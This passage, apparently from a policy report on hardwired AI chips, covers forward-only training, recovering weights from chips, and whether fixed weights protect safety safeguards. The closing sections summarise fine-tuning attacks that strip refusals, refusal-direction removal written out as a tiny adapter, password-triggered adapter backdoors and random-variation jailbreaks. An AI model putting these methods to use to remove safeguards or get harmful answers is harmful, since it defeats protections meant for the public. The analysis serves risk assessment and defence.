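Here L is the loss and ε sets the size of the change. The computer then replaces w with w − ηg, as in ordinary training. The weights move along z if adding z lowered the loss, and in the opposite direction if it raised the loss.

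For example, take a model with two weights, (1, 2), and the loss (w₁ − 3)² + (w₂ − 1)², which is 5 at the start. With z = (1, 1) and ε = 0.1, the loss is 4.82 at (1.1, 2.1) and 5.22 at (0.9, 1.9). The difference, −0.40, divided by 2ε = 0.2 gives −2, so the gradient estimate is −2z = (−2, −2). With η = 0.1, the new weights are (1.2, 2.2) and the loss falls to 4.68.

The true gradient is (−4, 2), so the first weight moved in the right direction and the second in the wrong one. The direction z = (1, −1) would have given the estimate (−6, 6). The two estimates average to (−4, 2), which is the true gradient.

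### Why large models make the estimate noisier

Each pair of forward passes yields one number, the slope of the loss along z, which mixes the effects of all the weights. Two directions were enough to separate the effects of two weights, but 8 billion weights would need 8 billion directions. With fewer, the estimate contains noise. Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding*, show that for directions made of 1s and −1s,

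expected squared error ÷ squared length of the gradient ≈ (d − 1) / n

where d is the number of weights and n the number of directions. In the example, d is 2 and n is 1, so the error should be as long as the gradient itself. It is: the estimate (−2, −2) misses (−4, 2) by (2, −4).

For a model with 8 billion weights and one direction, the squared error is 8 billion times the squared gradient, so almost all of each step is random movement. The model can still learn if the steps are small, because over thousands of steps the random parts largely cancel while the useful parts add up.

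The number of directions has to grow in proportion to the number of weights to keep the error constant. The computation for each forward pass grows in the same proportion, so the computation per step grows with the square of the model's size. Backpropagation gives the exact gradient for a batch using about as much computation as three forward passes, whatever the model's size.

### Fine-tuning a trained model

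*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) found that zeroth-order learning works on language models that have already been trained with backpropagation, though by this formula it should be hopeless. Its method, MeZO, stores the random seed that produced z and regenerates z when needed, so it takes about as much memory as inference. On one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, MeZO could fine-tune a model with 30 billion weights, while backpropagation with Adam could manage only 2.7 billion.

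The main tests of MeZO used OPT-13B, a 13-billion-weight model from Meta. MeZO ran for 20,000 steps, or 40,000 forward passes, while ordinary fine-tuning ran for 625 steps. On 7 of 11 tasks, MeZO matched ordinary fine-tuning to within 1% or did better, using a twelfth of the memory. Its worst result was on a small test of whether one statement follows from another, where it scored 69.6% and ordinary fine-tuning scored 83.9%.

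Malladi and colleagues explain this by the shape of the loss after pre-training. If the loss changes sharply along only a few directions, the speed of learning depends on the number of those directions, not the total number of weights. Consistent with this, MeZO worked only with prompts that made the new task resemble the text prediction the model had already learned.

Later tests found larger gaps between MeZO and ordinary fine-tuning. In *AdaMeZO* (2026), MeZO averaged 64.8% and ordinary fine-tuning 73.0% on six tasks, using a 350-million-weight model and 16 examples per category. *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) reports that trying many directions per step and taking far fewer steps gives better results than MeZO with less computation.

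Evolution strategies are a closely related method that suits tasks where only the final answer can be scored. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, made 30 copies of a model at each step, added different random noise to each copy's weights, and scored the answers that each copy wrote. They then moved the original weights by the average of the noise, weighted by the scores. They tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle where the solver must write an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. It beat two standard reinforcement learning methods on all seven models, even though they tuned the settings separately for each reinforcement learning run and used one fixed set for their own method. But Countdown is a narrow task, and part of the gain may come from learning how to format an answer.

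A practical problem remained. Each copy has its own version of every weight, so the chip has to fetch or generate billions of extra numbers per copy. EGGROLL, from Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, avoids this by building the noise for each grid of weights W from two short random lists, a and b. A layer's output for one copy is then

Wx + σ a (b · x)

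where σ sets the size of the noise. All the copies share W, and each needs only the small correction on the right. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, that means 8,192 random numbers per copy instead of 16.8 million. The correction has the same form as a LoRA adapter, so the chip does the same work as if it were serving many users with different adapters. EGGROLL reached up to 91% of the speed of plain inference.

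Kaya and Hashemi (2026) proved in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that such simple noise adds only 0.098% to the estimate's squared error for a grid of that size, as long as the loss is roughly linear over the range of the noise. Their version, LOO-ROLL, also halves the number of forward passes per direction by comparing each copy's score with the average of the others, instead of testing the opposite change as well.

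| Method | Model | Task | Score | Scale of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeZO | OPT-13B | Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 46.2 before, 84.7 after | 20,000 steps of two forward passes |
| Evolution strategies | Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 8.1% before, 61.2% after (reinforcement learning: 51.3%) | 30 copies per step |
| EGGROLL | RWKV-7, 14 billion weights | AIME 2024 (mathematics competition) | 13% before, 30% after | 32 GPUs for 12 hours |
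| LOO-ROLL | Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 52.8%, against 44.7% for EGGROLL in the same time | About 520 steps in 29 hours on two H100s |

The AIME result is imprecise because the gain amounts to about five of the competition's 30 questions. On HMMT, another competition, the same model improved only from 11% to 13%. Still, several groups have fine-tuned models of useful size on modest hardware without backpropagation.

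### Training a model from scratch

The results are much weaker when the model starts from random weights, before pre-training has simplified the loss. Liu, Lang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers have underexplored zeroth-order methods and should search smaller sets of directions, but they acknowledge that training from scratch has mostly been limited to small networks.

Sarkar and colleagues trained, without backpropagation, a small six-layer recurrent network that stores and computes everything in 8-bit integers. Its loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next character, was 3.40 bits per byte. A six-layer transformer trained with backpropagation on equally small batches had a loss of 3.58. But training the recurrent network took 1,048,576 perturbed copies per step and about 180 times as many GPU-hours as training the transformer. Both models were poor,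 since good language models get below one bit per byte on ordinary English.

Chaubard and colleagues tried to reduce the noise by dividing a model into parts that learn separately from different kinds of text. Each part has its own loss, so changes to one part add no noise to the estimates for the others. With 8.44 million weights and 150 GPU-hours, a model in two parts reached 2.54 bits per byte, compared with 2.89 to 3.04 for undivided models. Raising the number of directions from 64 to 1,024 did not help the undivided model, because each step took longer and fewer steps fit into the budget. Going from eight parts to 256 took 60 times as much computation and lowered the loss only from 2.47 to 2.42. The parts also can't learn from one another, which is a serious drawback for a general-purpose model. The largest from-scratch attempt they mention used a 2026 method called KronZO on GPT-2 Small,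 which has about 124 million weights.

By a rough extrapolation, training a model with 8 billion weights this way on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10²⁸ operations, or 9,000 times the arithmetic of DeepSeek-V3's main run. With 64 directions, each step takes 128 forward passes, about 43 times the arithmetic of backpropagation. A model with 8 billion weights would need about 950 times as many directions for the same relative error, which raises the handicap to roughly 40,000. A better method could lower this figure greatly, since the formula greatly overstated the difficulty of fine-tuning. But both the extrapolated handicap and the measured factor of 180 exceed the hundredfold handicap that Scher and Thiergart want.

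### Chips that accept new weights

It is physically possible to train a model on an inference-specialized chip. Such chips can probably run backpropagation if someone writes the software. Fine-tuning with forward-only learning doesn't require new training software, because the owner can use the maker's inference software and only has to load slightly different weights before each pass.

Loading speed then becomes important. Llama 3.1 8B takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so a connection of 32 gigabytes per second can load it in half a second. At that rate, loading the 40,000 altered versions that a MeZO run needs would take under six hours. On first-generation Groq chips, where each of about 70 chips could load its own share in parallel, it might take five minutes. If the maker's software took a minute to install each version, the same run would take four weeks, which would inconvenience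 a state but not stop it. EGGROLL would avoid most of the loading on any chip that can serve adapters.

Forward-only learning also weakens several of the other obstacles to training:

- **Number formats.** EGGROLL can train in the 8-bit integers that a chip uses for inference, so a card such as d-Matrix's Corsair would not need a format that suits gradients.
- **Flash memory.** A run that keeps the noise outside the flash has to rewrite the weights only once per update. LOO-ROLL's 520 updates are fewer than even short-lived flash can survive.
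- **Slow links between groups of chips.** The groups can generate the same noise from shared seeds and exchange only scores. A million scores of 4 bytes each would take ten seconds at 400 kilobytes per second, compared with eleven hours for one set of ordinary gradients.
- **Signed programs.** A supplier that checks each program for a backward pass would find none. It would have to approve the weights as well, so that the chip rejects altered versions.

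Power measurements would probably be less reliable too, because nearly all the work consists of ordinary forward passes.

Forward-only learning makes the most difference on fixed-architecture chips. If Sohu's control circuits had prevented the backward pass, the chip could have done at most a third of the work of ordinary training. It could still have done nearly all the work of zeroth-order learning, because it accepts new weights. Calling training "physically impossible" would therefore have been wrong for this grade of chip too, although training a large model from scratch would have remained impractical.

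### What can change on a hardwired chip

A hardwired chip cannot train its main weights by any learning method. If it has an adapter port, it could in principle score the thousands of perturbed copies of a model that EGGROLL uses, since each copy differs from the original only by a small correction. But the sum of those corrections generally contains as many values as the original weight grid, so the chip could not apply the full update.

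The owner can instead use zeroth-order learning on whatever remains rewritable, which on Taalas's HC1 means the adapters. If each of a MeZO run's 40,000 forward passes reads 16 examples of 250 tokens, the run would process 160 million tokens, which takes HC1 about 2.6 hours at 17,000 tokens per second. An adapter with 42 million weights takes up 84 megabytes, so loading an altered version for each pass at one gigabyte per second would add about an hour. This assumes that HC1 has enough SRAM for such an adapter and that its software lets the owner load new ones freely. Nobody appears to have published a test.

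The chip would not even have to output the probabilities behind its answers. Malladi and colleagues also trained OPT-13B using only a score for its written answers, which raised its SQuAD result from 46.2 to 78.5, compared with 84.7 when they used the usual loss.

A chip with no adapter port may still be trainable through its KV cache. Malladi and colleagues got almost the same SQuAD score, 84.2, with prefix tuning, which learns extra keys and values that the model treats as though they came from earlier tokens. Liu and colleagues' HNLPU has no adapters, but it keeps its KV cache in rewritable memory. If the owner could write to that cache directly, they could store a learned prefix there.

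All these methods rely on noisy estimates because the chip can't compute an exact gradient for an adapter deep in the network. The error signal for an adapter in layer 10 of 32 would have to travel back through the 22 layers above it, which the hardwired circuits don't allow.

The output layer is an exception. It turns the model's last internal list of numbers into a score for each token, and its gradient depends only on that list and on the difference between the predicted and correct probabilities. Chaubard and colleagues trained their output layers this way, with exact gradients and no backward pass through the rest of the network. If a hardwired chip output this list, a separate ordinary processor could run and train a new output layer. The new layer would still receive only the information that the chip's fixed layers pass on.

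For zeroth-order learning, a nearby processor only has to generate the random numbers, compare the scores and update the adapter, which takes little computation. To compute exact gradients, it would need its own copy of the weights and would have to run the backward pass, which for adapters takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The hardwired chip could spare the processor the forward pass, at most half of the total arithmetic, but only by sending out the intermediate results of every layer. Otherwise the processor would have to repeat the forward pass itself, and the chip would not help. A supplier that wants to prevent exact adapter training therefore has to control the processors around the chip.

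### What an adapter can add to a fixed model

Adapters are good at changing how a model uses abilities it already has. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that adapters trained with backpropagation match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, even when they are very small. They also match it on small and medium-sized supervised datasets, but fall behind when the dataset exceeds the adapter's capacity. An owner could therefore expect to teach a hardwired model a new answer format, a specialized task or a better approach to problems it can already sometimes solve.

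Restricting forward-only learning to adapters doesn't seem to make it much worse. In the tests by Malladi and colleagues, models learned at similar speeds with full fine-tuning, LoRA and prefix tuning. This is another sign that the number of weights matters less after pre-training than the noise formula suggests.

The amount of new knowledge a model can gain is a tighter limit. Each MeZO step gets one number from the training examples, the measured slope along z. Malladi and colleagues note that anyone with the original model can rebuild the fine-tuned one from the random seed and these numbers, which take up 2 bytes each. Everything the model learned from its examples in 20,000 steps therefore fits in 40 kilobytes, about 7,000 words of plain text. That can be enough to change a model's behavior, but not to teach it the contents of a medical library. Measuring more directions per step would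 raise the limit but require more forward passes.

Even an adapter trained with exact gradients is too small to replace what a larger model learns from trillions of tokens. Much of an adapter's benefit is also available without training. When Malladi and colleagues put solved examples in the prompt, OPT-13B's score on SQuAD rose from 46.2 to 75.9. A hardwired chip can also take solved examples in its prompt if its context is long enough.

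The chip's answers can also serve as training data for another model on hardware that can train.

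## Recovering the weights from a hardwired chip

An owner who also has hardware that can train models would gain more from a copy of the chip's weights than from its answers. Once the weights are in an ordinary file, the fixed silicon no longer prevents further training, because the owner can load them onto GPUs and train them there. One successful copy would serve every recipient of the chip, because the file can be shared.

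Recovering the weights from a chip is a concern only if the supplier hardwires a model whose weights are secret. The weights of Llama 3.1 8B, used in HC1, and gpt-oss 120B, used in HNLPU, are already public. A supplier could hardwire a secret model if the best models available for sharing are closed.

### From silicon to bits

Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering. They describe five steps for recovering a circuit from a chip:

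1. The analyst removes the package, usually with acid, and then takes off the chip's layers one at a time by etching, polishing or bombarding them with ions. The surface has to stay very flat, or one image will show parts of two layers. Analysts often cut through a spare chip first to learn how thick each layer is.
2. A scanning electron microscope (SEM) photographs each exposed layer as a grid of small, overlapping tiles.
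3. Software stitches the tiles together and lines up each layer with the next.
4. Other software labels the wires, vias and transistors in the images.
5. The analyst traces the connections to produce a netlist, a list of the chip's logic gates and how they connect.

Reading a mask ROM takes less work than tracing wires, because the analyst only has to check each spot in a regular grid for a connection.

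The analyst still has to learn which spot belongs to which weight and how the bits encode its value. They could work out both from an earlier chip of the same design that held a public model. For example, they could photograph an HC1, compare the pattern with the published weights of Llama 3.1 8B, and use the result to read a later Taalas chip with a secret model.

### Chips that researchers have read

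*CRESS*, a scoring system for attacks that involve reverse engineering, suggests that reading memory is one of the easier tasks. Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues (2026) interviewed specialists to decide how much each factor counts in the formula, then scored six attacks. Reading secret keys from unprotected memory scored as the most severe, at 7.36 out of 10. It needs only unstitched images and ordinary laboratory equipment, whereas stealing a circuit design requires a netlist and further analysis. But a key is a few hundred bits long and fits in a few images. At 10 nanometers per pixel, one layer of HC1 would fill about 490,000 images of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels, and the analyst would have to keep them all in order.

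*Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (2019) describes a closer case, in which researchers read the ROM that holds a PC processor's microcode, its built-in instructions. They removed the chip's layers from the top and found the ROM's grid at the seventh. Vias in the contact layer, which joins the transistors to the wiring, set the bits. The vias were too small to see with an optical microscope. The ROM had three 30-kilobyte blocks, or about 720,000 bits in total. HC1's 8 billion weights, at 3 to 6 bits each, take up 24 to 48 billion bits, 33,000 to 67,000 times as many.

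The best published measurements for larger areas come from *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2022), in which Puschner, Moos and colleagues looked for malicious changes in chips from four manufacturing generations, from 90 to 28 nanometers. They ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer and compared it with the design file. They found 37 of 40 planted changes among 3.4 million logic cells, and all three misses were on the 28-nanometer chip. An analyst with no design file would have a harder job, though a ROM's grid is much simpler than a field of logic cells.

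HC1 uses a 6-nanometer process, but Karadağ and colleagues found that the published research mostly covers chips from 180 to 28 nanometers. Only four papers deal with FinFETs, the transistors that chip makers introduced around 2012 for smaller processes, and none deals with the newest generation.

The public literature probably understates what governments can do. The equipment costs millions of dollars, and Karadağ and colleagues write that it is used in practice mainly for national security and supply-chain checks. A program funded by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, has removed layers evenly across whole 10-nanometer chips and photographed individual vias in their memory. Extracting the layout automatically from those images was still difficult.

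### Time to image a whole chip

Puschner and colleagues needed about 36 hours to photograph 0.962 square millimeters of the 28-nanometer chip. HC1 measures 815 square millimeters, so photographing one layer with the same microscope would take about three and a half years, or longer if HC1's smaller features needed finer pixels. A state could use several microscopes, each with its own copy of the chip, or buy a faster one. Microscopes with 91 parallel beams sell for more than a million dollars.

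X-rays can image a chip without destroying it. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* (2024) explains that X-rays pass through the whole chip, while electrons barely penetrate the surface, and that a computer can reconstruct the chip's interior from the way the X-rays scatter. The institute's team improved the resolution from 15 nanometers in 2017 to 4 in 2024, which is fine enough for modern transistors. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that collecting the data for one image takes 40 hours, and that upgrading the X-ray source could in theory cut this to one hour. At the team's scanning rate, 40 hours is enough to image roughly 130 cubic micrometers, a cube about 5 micrometers on a side.

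| Method | Time for one layer of HC1 |
|---|---|
| SEM, at the speed measured on the 28-nanometer chip | 3.5 years |
| SEM with one beam, 1.5 microseconds per 10-nanometer pixel | 141 days |
| SEM with 91 beams, same settings | Under 2 days, plus overhead |
| X-rays at 4 nanometers, for a slice 1 micrometer thick | 29,000 years |
| The same, at the speed hoped for after the upgrade | 720 years |

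Coarser X-ray scans cover more of a chip. *LamNI*, which describes an instrument for flat samples, reports a scan of a 16-nanometer chip that covered about 49 by 49 micrometers to a depth of 8 micrometers, at a resolution of 18.9 nanometers. Covering HC1 would still take about 334,000 such scans. Finer resolution also requires more X-ray photons. According to *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*, the number rises with the fourth power of the improvement in resolution, so going from 18.9 to 4 nanometers takes about 500 times as many.

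Software can make up for some of this, because chips follow strict design rules. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* uses that regularity to shorten the scan. The same approach would help with a ROM, since each spot can hold only a few possible patterns, though the software can't guess which pattern a spot holds. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, who include members of the record-setting team, write in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025) that such methods are currently too slow to inspect chips on a large scale. A country with thousands of identical chips has little reason to avoid destroying a few, so the electron microscope is the more realistic threat.

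### How many wrong bits a copy can tolerate

A neural network can still work when some bits of its weights are wrong, whereas a single wrong bit makes a stolen encryption key useless. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (2020) and its follow-up, *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021), study networks with quantized weights in which each bit flips with a small probability. The first found that limiting the weights to a narrow range during training makes a network more tolerant of these errors. The second found that recalculating certain averages inside the damaged network considerably reduces the harm. Someone with a faulty copy might therefore be able to improve it without knowing which bits are wrong. But these studies were about making chips more energy-efficient, and the follow-up's tests include networks that classify small images, so they do not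 establish how many wrong bits a language model can tolerate.

A rough limit follows from comparing reading errors with the rounding that quantization has already caused. Suppose a 4-bit weight has 16 evenly spaced values, Δ apart. An error in the lowest bit moves the weight by Δ, and errors in the other three move it by 2Δ, 4Δ and 8Δ. The average squared error is then

p × (1 + 4 + 16 + 64) × Δ² = 85pΔ²

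Rounding to the nearest value causes an average squared error of Δ²/12, where Δ is the gap between adjacent values. Misread bits cause the same average squared error when p, the fraction of bits misread, is 1/1,020, so a copy with one wrong bit in a thousand has about as much added noise as quantization caused. With one wrong bit in ten thousand, reading errors would add only a tenth as much. This comparison probably makes the copy look slightly better than it is, because reading errors include some large jumps and rounding errors do not.

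In the tests by Puschner and colleagues, dust or debris caused false alarms on 161 of 3.4 million cells, or about 0.005%. The same rate on HC1 would produce one to two million wrong bits, which by this estimate would add only a twentieth as much noise as 4-bit rounding. On the 28-nanometer chip alone, false alarms of all kinds affected 0.025% of cells, a rate that would still be tolerable. Smaller features could raise the rate.

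An analyst could also read two copies of the chip and compare the results. If a random 0.005% of the bits in each reading were wrong, both readings would be wrong on only about 60 to 120 of HC1's bits, and a third copy could settle the few million bits on which they disagree. Karadağ and colleagues note that analysts need several samples for a perfect result anyway, because mistakes in removing layers are irreversible.

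Systematic errors are much more dangerous. Swapping two columns of a weight grid throughout a layer, or misreading the code for one value everywhere, could ruin the model even if every via was read correctly. The owner has a good way to find such errors, though, because they can compare the copy's answers to any prompt with those of an intact chip. With GPUs, the owner could also train the copy to match the chip's answers, which would fix many of the remaining errors.

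### The $50,000 estimate

Li claims that building weights into the ITA chip raises the cost of stealing them from $2,000 to more than $50,000, and expects the physical work to take three to six months on a 28-nanometer chip. The equipment would cost $500,000 to $2 million to buy, or $5,000 to $10,000 a day to rent.

These figures don't fit together well. At Li's rental prices, $50,000 pays for only five to ten days. Renting the equipment for the full three to six months would cost about $450,000 to $1.8 million, before salaries. Li's only source for the physical attack is a 2011 survey of semiconductor reverse engineering, which predates hardwired language models. A modern chip might cost more to attack because its features are smaller, or less because a ROM's regular grid is easier to read than the logic Li had in mind.

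Even the high estimate of $1.8 million would not deter a state. It is less than 4% of the $50 million or more that Li estimates for training a frontier model, and about a third of DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for its final training run. A country that had given up its training chips could not train such a model at any price, so the weights would be worth more to it than these training costs.

Larger models would cost more to read because they fill several different chips. HNLPU spreads gpt-oss 120B over 16 chips. At Li's rates, reading a secret model of that size would cost $7 million to $29 million, minus any savings from reusing the same methods. The supplier would pay more to install a new model on the same design, $44.3 million by Liu and colleagues' first estimate. The copied model would also still be useful after six months of work.

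### Weights in wires and weights near the transistors

HNLPU's weights lie in metal layers M8 to M11, where wires are wider than those near the transistors. An analyst who starts from the top reaches these layers early, with fewer chances to damage the chip. The wider wires can also be photographed with larger pixels, and doubling the width of a pixel cuts the number of pixels to a quarter. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) cites an estimate that good images of the contact layer cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer.

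But reaching the upper layers first is only a small advantage, because Puschner and colleagues got to the lowest layer directly from the back. Upper-layer weights may also be harder to decode, because an HNLPU weight depends on where a wire leads, while a ROM bit depends on a single spot. The analyst would have to follow about 7.5 billion wires per chip through four layers, and a small error in aligning two layers could make them trace a whole group of wires to the wrong regions.

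No published test compares recovering weights from HNLPU with recovering them from a mask ROM. HNLPU's weights are probably easier to photograph but harder to turn into numbers, and the ROM is probably the easier target overall. A supplier should not assume that either position makes the weights safe.

### Power draw and the connection to the host

An owner might also recover weights from a working chip by measuring its power draw or electromagnetic emissions. In differential power analysis, the attacker predicts how much electrical activity each possible value of a weight would cause for many known inputs, then checks which value's predictions best match the measurements. A 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values. Li warns that fixed weights are vulnerable because they produce the same pattern every time, so an attacker can average out noise over millions of cycles. The equipment would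 cost about $70,000.

The number of weights is the main obstacle. Attacks of this kind usually recover keys of 128 or 256 bits, not billions of weights, and a hardwired chip uses so many weights at once that each has only a tiny effect on the total. HC1's speed would help the attacker, since the chip could process a million tokens in about a minute. The attacker could also use the same recording to recover every weight in a layer, but would need to know the inputs to each layer, so mistakes in recovering the early layers would spread to later ones. Li reports no test of such an attack.

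To defend against it, Li suggests varying the chip's clock and adding electrical noise, which would cost $2 to $5 per device, or masking, which disguises the intermediate values. Li expects masking and added noise to increase the chip's area and power draw by 10% to 20%. HC1 is already close to the largest size a factory can print, so similar overhead would leave room for only about 7 billion weights.

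ITA has a simpler weakness that Li's security analysis does not mention. The host computer supplies the input to the first layer and receives the keys and values the chip calculates from it. An owner could send an input with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, and the chip would return one column of the key weights and one column of the value weights, perhaps rescaled. For a model with 4,096 inputs per layer, 4,096 such inputs would reveal about 34 million weights without laboratory equipment. Weights in later layers would be harder to recover because the inputs to those layers pass through other calculations inside the chip. A supplier of secret weights would therefore want a design that keeps all intermediate results on the chip, which HC1 and HNLPU could do more easily than ITA.

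### Hiding the weights from a microscope

**Camouflage.** A designer can use circuits that look alike but behave differently. *Digital IP Protection Using Threshold Voltage Control* (2016) proposes varying the voltage at which a transistor switches on, which depends more on the impurities in its silicon than on its shape. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) found that some ordinary logic cells, not designed as camouflage, are also hard to tell apart in a public set of scanning electron microscope images, although better imaging might distinguish them.

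Weights stored as differences in impurities would not show up in ordinary SEM images, but Hepp and colleagues mention that passive voltage contrast can reveal such differences. This kind of storage would also be expensive to update, because each new model would need new masks for the transistors as well as the metal layers. *Designing with Deception* (2025), which develops camouflaged circuits, concedes that no single defense works against every adversary. In the *CRESS* formula, a countermeasure likewise lowers the ease-of-attack part of the score by only 37%.

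**Encryption.** The ROM could hold encrypted weights that the chip decrypts with a secret key. But HC1 uses all 3 to 6 gigabytes of its weights for every token, so at 17,000 tokens per second it would have to decrypt 50 to 100 terabytes per second. That would use up much of the area and energy that hardwiring saves. A chip that uses metal embedding never reads its weights out as data, so it has nothing to decrypt.

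Keeping only a lookup table of weight values secret would be cheaper but would offer little protection. A table for 3-bit codes has only eight entries, and an analyst could work out most of them from how often each code occurs, because small weights are much more common than large ones.

Encrypting the weights also requires keeping the key secret. Li recommends secure boot and physical unclonable functions for frontier models. Physical unclonable functions are circuits that derive a key from tiny random differences between chips, so the key does not appear in the layout. They could protect the key, but not weights that the chip stores unencrypted in its wiring.

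**Splitting.** The supplier could leave some weights out of the fixed silicon and load them into SRAM whenever the chip starts, so that imaging the chip under a microscope would reveal only part of the model. Li describes a similar chip, designed to allow updates rather than to keep the weights secret, that holds 30% to 40% of them in SRAM. Li expects it to keep 70% to 80% of ITA's energy advantage. Storing that share of a model with 8 billion 4-bit weights would take 1.2 to 1.6 gigabytes of SRAM, about three times as much as a Groq 3 LPU has. A smaller share would fit more easily, but the chip's owner could train replacements for the missing weights by comparing a copy's answers with the chip's.

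The supplier would also have to encrypt the loaded weights before delivering them, or the owner could record them as they are loaded. An owner who found a way to write to that SRAM could load its own weights, so hiding more of the model this way might let the owner train more of it.

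## Fixed weights as protection against tampering and an obstacle to safety updates

An owner who cannot rewrite a model's weights cannot retrain the model to remove its safeguards. That could make a hardwired chip safer to share than a model with published weights. But the supplier cannot rewrite the weights either, so a flaw that nobody noticed before manufacture stays in every chip.

### How fine-tuning removes safeguards

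Developers add many of a model's safeguards near the end of training, by teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. This changes how the model responds but removes little of what it knows, so a small amount of further training can reverse it. In 2023, Qi and colleagues largely removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. The same year, Lermen and colleagues spent under $200 fine-tuning the largest Llama 2 chat model until it refused only about 1% of harmful requests.

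Newer models are just as easy to alter. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways and rated their answers to harmful requests from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a full and convincing answer. For each model and attack, it tried 40 combinations of training settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%. Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best on it. Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of the model in Taalas's HC1, reached 0.88, and the 70-billion-weight version reached 0.93 after training on 64 harmful examples. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safeguards, so an owner can weaken them by accident.

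Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B that researchers had hardened against tampering. One method, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the hardened model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary version. Defenses did better against a weak attack that used at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. In that test, a defense called Booster cut a model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defenses might prevent accidents, but they would not stop a state from tampering with a model.

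Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' general knowledge.

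The filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt. Circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful topics, made this much harder. But no defense withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt.

### When fixed weights protect the safeguards

Filtering and circuit breaking together fail on open weights when an attacker both fine-tunes the model and puts information in the prompt. This is a good argument for fixed weights, because the owner of a hardwired chip with no way to load adapters could still use the prompt but could not fine-tune the model. The two defenses might then work together. Nobody has tested this on a hardwired chip, and O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with quiz questions, not real laboratory tasks.

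The protection also depends on keeping the weights secret. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B, remove its safeguards and run the altered copy on a good home computer, so building the model into HC1 does not stop people from using it without safeguards. Fixed weights would help somewhat more with a large public model, because a recipient with only hardwired chips would have little hardware that could run an altered copy.

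HC1's support for LoRA adapters is another gap, because a LoRA attack does not need to change the main weights. The Finnish electronics magazine ETN writes that a model burned into silicon cannot be fine-tuned without a new chip, which is right only for those weights. In the TamperBench tests, LoRA attacks averaged 0.81, almost the same as the 0.82 for fine-tuning all the weights.

Even a tiny adapter could be enough. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in 13 open chat models depended mostly on one direction in the models' internal lists of numbers. They found the direction r by comparing the average lists for harmful and harmless prompts. They then removed it from each layer's output y:

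y − r(r · y)

For example, if y = (4, 6) and r = (0.6, 0.8), then r · y is 7.2, and the new output is (−0.32, 0.24), which has no component along r. Since y = Wx, the correction equals B(Ax) with B = −r and A = rᵀW, which is a rank-1 LoRA adapter. Such adapters for Llama 3.1 8B would need about 850,000 numbers, 2% as many as a typical adapter, so a supplier could not protect the safeguards by limiting adapter size.

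### Omitting adapters or requiring signatures

A supplier could leave out the adapter port, but the chip would be less useful. 79Labs' *astraforge 8b TCR* is a 160-megabyte adapter that helps Llama 3.1 8B use software tools. 79Labs reports that the adapter raised the share of correct tool calls from 0.59 to 0.90, compared with 0.81 for its own fine-tuned 70-billion-weight model. The company ran these tests itself, on a task it had trained the adapter for, so the typical loss from omitting the port is probably smaller. Putting solved examples in the prompt could also recover some of that loss. The supplier would also have to stop owners from writing to the KV cache, since a learned prefix stored there can do much the same job as an adapter.

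The chip could instead accept only adapters with the supplier's digital signature. A recipient who wanted a custom adapter would have to submit it for approval, perhaps along with its training data, which a hospital or ministry might not want to share. The supplier would have to check whether the adapter weakens the safeguards. Simple tests would catch many adapters that do, including those that do so by accident, but they could miss one that behaves normally until a prompt contains a secret password. The supplier could reduce this risk by offering a fixed set of adapters it had trained itself, such as ones for translation, medicine and programming.

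### Prompts that defeat safeguards

Fixed weights do not prevent jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that both open and closed models can be vulnerable to them. The company that runs a closed model can watch for repeated attempts, block the user and correct the model. The owner of a hardwired chip can search for a jailbreak in private, and one that works will keep working on every copy of the chip.

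HC1's speed would make the search easier. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues tried up to 10,000 random variations of each harmful request, using changes such as odd capitalization and scrambled letters. They got a harmful answer from GPT-4o for 89% of the requests. At 17,000 tokens per second, one HC1 could generate 10,000 answers of 100 tokens each in about a minute, not counting the time to read the prompts.

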